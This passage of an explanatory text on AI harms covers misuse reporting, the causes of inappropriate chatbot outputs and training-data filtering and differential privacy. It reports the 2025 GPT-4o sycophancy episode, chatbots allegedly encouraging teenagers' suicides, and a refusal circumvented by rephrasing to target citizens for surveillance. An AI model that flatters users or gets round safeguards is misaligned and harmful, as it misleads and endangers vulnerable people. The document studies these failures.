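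Some other findings suggest that behaviour did change. Use of the model to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves of the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The typical account used 16 techniques in both periods, so the later records do not seem to be simply more complete. But investigators who had learned to look for intruders inside networks would also find more of them, so these figures do not establish whether behaviour changed.

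A rise in the share of risky accounts also does not show that their number has risen. Guru and colleagues state that more people are using AI for cyberattacks, but a study of selected accounts cannot establish this. Establishing it would require the total number of malicious accounts in each period, including those Anthropic missed.

The study gives firmer support to a narrower claim, that the number of techniques an attacker uses is no longer a reliable sign of skill. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A wide range of techniques used to suggest an experienced attacker, but a model can now supply many of them. The most dangerous operation in the data, a state-sponsored spying campaign with the maximum score of 100,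 used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low risk. It stood out because the attackers had set up the model to carry out one stage after another with little human help.

### The limits of company threat reports

A well-documented case can show that something is possible. The Mali case, for example, is strong evidence that one person with a commercial model could build the software for a national surveillance system. A single case can also reveal methods that other companies should look for.

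They are much less useful for judging how common misuse is. Anthropic chose which operations to publish and says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Publishing nine influence operations and six weapons cases therefore doesn't imply that influence operations are more frequent. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that systematic figures are scarce, and a collection of unusual cases can't supply them.

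For a few of the cases, outside sources support Anthropic's account of who was involved or what methods they used. Microsoft had described the Russian group's way of reaching hotel guests two months before Anthropic did. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio operation and independently confirmed who was involved. A surveillance product that Anthropic found under construction closely matched a company brochure that the journalists' network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. These sources can't confirm how much Claude contributed, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

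For most of the other cases, readers have to trust Anthropic's summary. The company has good reasons to hold back details, which could teach attackers or expose innocent scientists, but it also has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. To its credit, the report includes embarrassing failures. In one, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but when they rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

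Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have kept criminals away, as the company suggests, or some may have got through without being noticed.

A company also sees only what happens on its own service. One platform for biologists was set up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Such a request might appear in Anthropic's records as a successful refusal, or not at all, even though the researcher got an answer elsewhere. Sharing information between companies helps. Anthropic discovered a network of fake political posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

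Better figures would require choosing accounts at random. If outside reviewers examined 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and judged 12 of them malicious, the estimated rate would be about 0.12 percent, with a calculable margin of error. If they repeated this every six months with the same methods, better detection would be a much less likely explanation for a rise in the rate. However, the reviewers would have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent people, and they might still miss people who spread their work over several accounts or companies.

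## How inappropriate outputs arise without an attacker

Unlike misuse, inappropriate outputs can arise when nobody means harm, as when the hospital's assistant falsely reassured the patient with chest pain. Such outputs have four main causes. A model can imitate abusive or prejudiced text from its training data. It can learn during post-training that people reward agreement. Its safe behaviour can weaken over a long conversation. And it usually has no information about whether the user is a doctor, a child or someone in crisis.

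### Imitation of the training text

A base model learns to write from web text, which includes insults and prejudice. If a prompt reads like the start of an angry forum post, an angry continuation is more probable than a polite one. The model can also reproduce stereotypes without any hostile wording. If most surgeons in the training text are men, it will continue "the surgeon took off" with "his gloves" more often than "her gloves".

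RealToxicityPrompts, a test from 2020, showed how easily early models produced abuse. It collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had models continue each one 25 times. Perspective, an automatic tool from Google, then gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it rude or disrespectful. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless openings. Because each opening had 25 chances to go wrong, a small risk per continuation is enough to produce this result. If every continuation carried the same risk p, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which makes p about 2.7 percent.

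Toxicity scores depend more on wording than on meaning. A woman's message that quotes an insult to complain about it may get a high score, while a polite remark that people from her country are happiest in simple jobs may get a low one.

Post-training has since made such outputs rare in assistants, but they can still occur when a prompt gives the model a character to play. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which ChatGPT gave toxic or discriminatory replies about particular groups when assigned certain personas.

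Researchers need a different kind of test for prejudice without rude words. StereoSet, also from 2020, gave models three versions of a sentence about a group of people. One contained a stereotype, one its opposite and one a meaningless word. The stereotype score s is the percentage of items in which the model gave the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. An even-handed model would score 50, but so would one that chose at random. The researchers therefore combined s with a language score, which measures how often the model preferred a meaningful version to the meaningless one:

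combined score = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The largest version of GPT-2 had a language score of about 88 and a stereotype score of about 60, so its combined score was 88 × 40 / 50, or about 70. The smallest version was worse at language but preferred stereotypes less often, with a stereotype score of about 56.

To test for unequal treatment, researchers change only the group that a sentence mentions or implies. They might ask an assistant what salary Emily should request, ask again about Lakisha, and compare the figures over many pairs. A model that favours women in half the pairs and men in the other half can look fair on average. The pairs also cover only the groups and situations the researchers thought of, and a small difference in probabilities may never affect the help a real user gets.

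### Rewards for agreement

The nurses at the invented hospital preferred warm, reassuring replies, so the assistant learned to give them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, often through "overly flattering or agreeable" responses.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had in spring 2025. During post-training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

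Suppose a man tells the model he plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Weight of quality and approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours frankness with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, although the ratings of both answers do not change.

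OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, since users are likely to approve of a sycophantic model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing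 instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses a weakness of thumbs ratings, which record how an answer feels at the time. The patient with chest pain, for example, would probably have given a thumbs-up to the answer he received.

### Long conversations

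OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

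The likely reason is that a model bases each token on the whole conversation so far. When a user's first message mentions suicide, little else influences the answer, so the response learned in training dominates. After 300 gloomy messages, a sudden change of tone is a less probable continuation. The conversation also includes the model's own earlier answers, so one bad answer makes another more likely.

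Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards do not weaken. If each answer had a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 300 answers would have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. To show that safe behaviour weakens during a conversation, researchers have to compare early and late answers to similar messages. Single-question tests cannot reveal either this weakening or the risk that accumulates with length.

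OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of long conversations. The company had picked scenarios in which failure was likely, so the models should do better in ordinary conversations. But the announcement does not define "reliability", so the figure could refer to individual answers or to whole conversations, and the second would be a much stronger result.

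### An unknown reader

A language model has only the text, so it can't see that a user is twelve years old or in tears, as a pharmacist could. The same words can come from very different people. OpenAI gives the example of someone who cheerfully says that two nights without sleep have made them invincible, so they can drive around the clock. A novelist might type that to try out dialogue, but from someone in a manic episode it is an emergency. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might treat the statement as play and reinforce the belief.

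The company originally specified one ideal behaviour for all users. It later added protections for users it knew were under 18, but these don't cover children who give a false age or none.

Whether medical advice is appropriate also depends on who reads it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. A neurologist who knows a patient's history may reasonably want help with such a schedule, but giving it to an unsupervised patient would be dangerous, whether or not the allegation is true.

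### Results from 2026

ForesightSafety Bench (Tong et al., 2026) tested 18 models with harmful requests. The table shows the results for direct requests, without jailbreaks. A failure is an answer the benchmark counted as harmful, and the averages weight all models equally.

| Category | Models with no failures | Average failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, hate and stereotyping | 12 | 1.4% | 14% |
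| Sexual content, including content about minors | 7 | 4.0% | 14% |
| Self-harm, violence and worsened distress | 15 | 0.4% | 4% |

The models have clearly improved since GPT-3, but a score of zero does not prove that a model is safe. Every rate in these categories is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests that each has 50 questions. A model that fails 5.8 percent of such questions in the long run would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 50.

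DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model specialised for long reasoning, had the highest failure rates on questions about hate and sexual content. The ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 failed none of the hate questions and 2 percent of the sexual ones. Tong and colleagues interpret the gap as a trade-off between reasoning and safety. Speciale may also have had less safety training, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

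Results were much worse on medicines than on self-harm, where neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor Gemini 3 Flash failed a question. On questions about commonly misused drugs, a separate judge model marked 63.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 58.5 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's as failures. At least five models from different companies had a failure rate of exactly 58.5 percent, so that figure may reflect the choice of questions or the judge's standards more than the models.

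The drug questions also test whether a model gives out hazardous knowledge, which is different from giving bad advice to a sincere patient. Nearly all the models did well on the benchmark's industry tests, which include healthcare and law. But a tenant who asks how long she has to challenge an eviction might get a deadline that applies in another country. Neither her question nor the answer looks harmful, so only a grader who knows the local law would catch the mistake.

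### People in crisis

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent, including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to the model. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If 0.15 percent of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about a million people, though users of other systems may differ from ChatGPT's.

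With conditions this rare, detection errors can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else, about 600 people. The estimate would be 1,500 users, or 0.15 percent, when the true figure was 0.1 percent. The estimate can also be too low, because a person can be in danger without writing anything explicit. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

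The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many people become suicidal or psychotic without a chatbot being involved, and some of them will then write to one. To assess whether the model makes things better or worse for them, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists grade more than 1,800 answers in difficult test conversations, and it also ran a larger automated test. The table shows the results for the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used from October 2025.

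| Subject | Clinicians' grades, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% fewer undesired answers | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores show a much larger improvement. For psychosis and mania, the share of answers that fell short dropped by 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. The clinicians' results are not directly comparable because they compared the new model with a different predecessor, but their more modest figures deserve at least as much attention. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, with pairs reaching the same verdict in 71 to 77 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins.

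Both methods measure how well answers follow OpenAI's own guidelines. A test conversation involves no real patient, so it cannot show whether someone felt calmer afterwards or called a doctor. Finding that out would require following real users over time, with their consent.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Some of the most serious allegations concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia alleged that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her son to take his own life. He also had sexualised conversations with it. If the allegations are right, several causes of inappropriate output acted together,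 since the model was playing a role and its user was a child who had formed an attachment to it.

Other families filed similar suits. The company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint in January accusing the service of encouraging suicide and exposing minors to sexual content.

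Character.AI had by then changed its service, announcing a ban in October 2025 on open-ended chats for users under 18 (Fortune, 2026). The number of children affected may be large. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, there were more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

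Character.ai announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, so the bankruptcy doesn't measure the harm it did. The service may continue, since *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that had bid over $32 million for the platform and would keep it running.

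OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Fortune reports that OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for his death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints and the suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company by 1 December.

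The number of lawsuits does not measure how often harm occurs, because it also depends on whether families find the conversations, find a lawyer and decide to sue. Saved conversations are strong evidence of what a model wrote but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, especially when the person was already unwell, as JURIST reports that Setzer was. Settlements leave that question open. Garcia had argued for strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a dangerous product without having been careless, but a family would normally still have to prove that the product caused the harm. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes relatives who are now testing in a San Francisco court whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

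A model should not encourage a child to die, whether or not a court can show that its answers caused a death.

### Companions and loneliness

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey that gives a sense of how many young people might be exposed to such conversations. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI companions must have human friends too.

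People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, time with AI may leave people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. Gallup's researchers say their data cannot show which explanation is right. A study that followed the same people for a year could show whether loneliness or AI use usually came first. An experiment that asked randomly chosen users to stop for a month would give better evidence of cause, but it would miss effects that take longer to appear.

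The survey also did not examine what the companions wrote, and whether a teenager is lonely or contented does not reliably show whether the conversations were appropriate. The figures therefore show how common these relationships are, but not how often they go wrong.

### Who decides what is inappropriate

All of these measurements depend on someone's idea of an appropriate answer. Tong and colleagues, who work mainly at institutions in Beijing, count "historical or political distortion" as a failure under misinformation, but governments and historians in different countries disagree about what counts as distortion. Their sexual category includes the sexualisation of minors, which would be a failure almost anywhere, but also explicit pornography and very detailed advice on sexual technique. Some adults would find that advice useful, so part of a model's failure rate may reflect a difference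 in standards.

Even experts sometimes disagree about whether an answer is appropriate. OpenAI consulted clinicians from a network that spans 60 countries, and they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers they graded. Some of those disagreements may come from mistakes, but others probably reflect differences of professional opinion, such as how firmly to contradict a delusion.

Li and colleagues used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. People complained most often about unreliable answers. Those who wrote about unfairness tended to describe it as something that had hurt them personally. The researchers began with top-ranking posts, so the results show which complaints were popular among Reddit users and may not represent the public.

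A single strict standard can be applied without knowing who is asking. It protects the twelve-year-old who claims to be thirty, and a developer can test it once for everyone. But it also gets in the way of the hospital pharmacist who needs a table of lethal doses, the adult novelist, and the 17-year-old who wants to write a long story with a chatbot. A refusal can also do harm when a person in distress has nobody else to ask.

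The alternative is to adjust answers to the user's age, profession and country. This suits the hospital, which can give pharmacists their own login and let them see information that patients cannot. It is much harder for a public chatbot, because anyone can claim to be a doctor, and properly checking age or profession means collecting more private information. Adjusting to local standards can also be a problem, because a government might demand that a model respect national custom in order to stop it from discussing a minority.

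There is less disagreement about the gravest cases. Hardly anyone argues that a model should sexualise a child or encourage suicide, so the rules against these can be the same everywhere. For most other content, the better standard depends on how reliably a service can tell its users apart and on which mistake does more damage. A wrong guess about the reader may cause offence when the model tells a joke about a neighbouring country, but it can kill when the model gives a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication, so the service has much stronger reason to find out who is asking before it provides the schedule.

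## Limiting what a model learns: data filtering, deduplication and differential privacy

The hospital could have protected Anna Berg most reliably by keeping her history out of the model's weights. Developers can limit what a model learns in three main ways. Filtering the training data can reduce all three kinds of harm. Removing repeated passages (deduplication) and training with differential privacy mainly prevent leakage.

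### From blocklist to removal

Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody can read them all. Developers usually start with a cheap check and save the expensive one for the documents that need it:

1. A program compares every document with a blocklist of words or patterns.
2. A classifier, a separate model that labels text, reads the documents that the blocklist flagged and gives each one a score.
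3. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program deletes the document or blacks out part of it.

Filtering personal data starts with a search for patterns, such as the format of an email address or a patient number. A classifier is then used to distinguish names from other words, such as "Berg" the surname from "Berg" the mountain. Redacting a name from a medical note is usually better than deleting the note, because the model can still learn medicine from the rest.

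To reduce inappropriate output, developers can filter abusive text out of the training data, for which they need a list of slurs and a classifier that can tell an attack from a complaint that quotes one. A filter meant to reduce misuse removes hazardous knowledge instead, using a list of technical terms and a classifier trained on papers that experts have labelled.

Developers often combine these measures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal details and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. They deferred filters for specific harms to future training.

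Most companies publish little about their filters. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of an open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a researcher who has helped test such filters, called the companies "incredibly secretive".

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Biderman's group published the details of its own filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the whole collection, and for the others they first removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested the models on harmless stand-in knowledge, such as facts about viruses and laboratory methods that someone making such a weapon would also need.

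A language model picked technical terms from 15,231 papers to create a blocklist of 6,178. A program then flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.42 percent of the pre-training collection. A gentler filter passed flagged documents to a classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

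The researchers then gave the models biology questions with four possible answers. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the models each answer separately and compared the probabilities the models gave them.

| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier |
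|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 35.25% |
| Biology, answers shown separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25.74% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |

When the filtered models saw the answers separately, they did no better on the biology tests than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the strictest filter cut the model's advantage over guessing by only 42 percent, from 17.97 to 10.37 points. Some of the remaining advantage may come from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

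Anthropic found a similar effect when it filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that a model's score on another four-option test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This removed a third of its advantage over the 25 percent expected from guessing, with no significant drop in its other abilities. Neither experiment measured whether filtering would stop a person from making a weapon.

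### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a data filter is much more useful if its effect survives retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of biology papers they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with defences added after pre-training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text also weakened those added defences, but it did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

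This resistance costs little to overcome if someone already has the right text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text is harder to get, since the stand-in papers and test questions cost their creators more than $200,000. Getting the text is a real obstacle for a novice, but much less of one for a trained biologist who knows the literature.

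Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 for the largest model.

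Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to relearn by also training against the removed text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

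That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels. The figure is far below the 300 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiments, partly because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured text prediction, which recovers quickly, instead of question answering.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions about the biology removed from their training data. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, though the researchers point out that the user could then search for them too, so the model might add little.

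### What a filter gets wrong

Lowering a filter's threshold for removing text makes it miss less harmful text but remove more useful text. The Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98 percent of the target documents in a test set, but in the more varied of two test sets, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets.

The share was probably much lower in the real collection, because target documents made up about a third of that test set and are far rarer on the web. At an ordinary threshold, the classifier would have removed only 0.94 percent of the pre-training documents, while the blocklist removed 8.42 percent. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed were harmless. Its terms included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so a page of ordinary vaccination advice could easily have contained two of them.

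This loss barely affected scores on the general tests, but a hospital might notice it. An assistant trained on no text about inactivated vaccines could give a parent a poor answer, and the hospital would have traded a risk of misuse for a risk of inappropriate output. Filters for abuse can also do lasting harm to the people they are meant to protect. If a classifier mistakes a minority's everyday speech for abuse and the filter removes it, the model learns less about how that group writes.

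Removing words instead of whole documents keeps more of the training data. For example, an article about the war in Syria might contain two sentences about a skin disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the medical tokens in such articles and let their models learn from the rest. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent was about a 30th. Token filtering slightly worsened the models' performance in biology, the nearest subject, but they detected no damage in more distant subjects.

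Those results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A classifier can also score well on a test set and still label real training data badly. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier did best on documents that a language model had written for the test. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without a filter.

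Developers have to train a model to find such mistakes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these experiments as costly, slow and prone to error. Developers could instead tolerate some missed documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that steer hazardous knowledge into a small group of weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. In some experiments this worked even when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples.

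### Why behaviour is harder to filter than knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts, such as those about a virus, come from a small part of the training data, in documents that share a technical vocabulary. If a filter removes nearly all of these documents, the model cannot work out the facts from the remaining text. But an insult needs only common words and a hostile tone, which a model can learn from novels, court reports and everyday arguments.

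A model may also need to see abuse in training to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes the related argument that learning from toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

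Rathi and Radford found that this problem need not arise when the filter removes knowledge. They trained their models to decline health questions, and the token-filtered model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining ordinary requests any more often. They explain this by saying that medical words are unfamiliar to the filtered model, so it can easily learn to treat them differently. The words in an abusive message, by contrast, are familiar from harmless text.

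Filtering can do little to stop a model from writing the fraudster's refund letter, because the hospital's genuine letters teach the same skill. Cybersecurity combines both problems, since defenders need to understand attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defence, and whether a model could develop dangerous abilities from harmless data.

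Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a related problem in models trained on false facts. Two datasets taught the same falsehood and showed no visible difference in harmful content, but one led to more harmful answers.

Screening for slurs or dangerous terms is unlikely to find such data. The classifier in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead predicts whether many similar examples would push a model towards bad behaviour. Developers can also test the finished model. The misbehaviour found in *Knowingly Wrong* was broad enough for standard tests to detect.

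### Removing repeats

Anna Berg's history contained no abuse or hazardous knowledge. It was at risk partly because it appeared in the training data eleven times. Later training on other text can weaken the effect of one copy, but each repeat strengthens it again.

*Merlin* (2026) reports that exact duplicates make up 6.7 percent of the web collection C4 and 18.6 percent of a collection of news articles. It adds that Lee and colleagues reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold in 2022 by removing repeated passages. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), other researchers retrained models on deduplicated data and found much lower privacy risks, which is good evidence that duplicates had caused much of the leakage.

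Exact copies are easy to find, but small differences can hide a repeat. If a doctor changes the date each time Berg's history is pasted into a note, no two complete notes are identical. *Merlin* cites research in which near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. If those effects add up, one original and ten near-copies have about the same effect as nine exact copies (1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9).

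A program can find near-copies by dividing each document into short, overlapping runs of words and looking for pairs of documents that share most of them. The hospital would have to set the threshold for "most" carefully, because two patients' discharge notes may share a long template and differ only in the diagnosis. If the threshold were too low, the program could delete one patient's note as a copy of the other's.

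Shorter repeated fragments can also contribute to memorization. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that models began to reproduce after further training, although the data contained no exact duplicates of them. Removing the text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeating the training left only 10 of them memorized.

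Deduplication does not protect every unique passage. GPT-2 has output text from a single web page. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that even when every passage occurs equally often, a model memorizes some earlier than others. Training several times on the same collection also repeats every passage, including those with no duplicates.

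### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee for every record, including an unusual one that occurs only once. If a hospital trained one model on all its notes and another on the same notes with one removed, the guarantee would limit how much the results could differ.

Call the full collection D, the collection without the note D′, and the training procedure M. Training includes random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let S be any set of those possible models, such as all those that would complete a patient's note with the right diagnosis. The guarantee is:

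Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small extra allowance. The inequality must hold for every set S and every choice of the missing record, and also when D and D′ are swapped.

For ε = 1, the multiplier is 2.718. Suppose training without the patient's note has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that gives the right diagnosis, because some models will guess it from general patterns. With the note, the chance can be at most about 2.7 percent, plus δ. For ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4 percent, plus δ. For ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee allows the chance to rise from 1 percent to certainty.

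The same limit applies to membership inference. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that a man's note was in a clinic's training data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no analysis of the finished model should raise that estimate above 2.718 / (1 + 2.718), or about 73 percent.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve the guarantee by changing how each record affects the weights:

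1. The program draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to predict that record better.
3. It clips any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. In a model with two weights, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the limit is 1, the program divides both numbers by 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8).
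4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to the total for each weight.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
6. It repeats these steps with new batches, while keeping account of how much privacy the whole process has used up.

A note about a rare disease may have a large gradient, because the model predicts it badly. Clipping limits how far that note can move the weights, and the noise hides whether it was in the batch. The model still learns patterns that occur in thousands of notes, because their gradients point in a similar direction while the noise tends to cancel out. Choosing batches at random adds protection, since nobody knows which steps used a given note.

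Google pre-trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights, entirely with this method. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, because a larger batch spreads the same noise over more records. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips.

The researchers checked for memorization by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text. The table shows how much quality VaultGemma lost.

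| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

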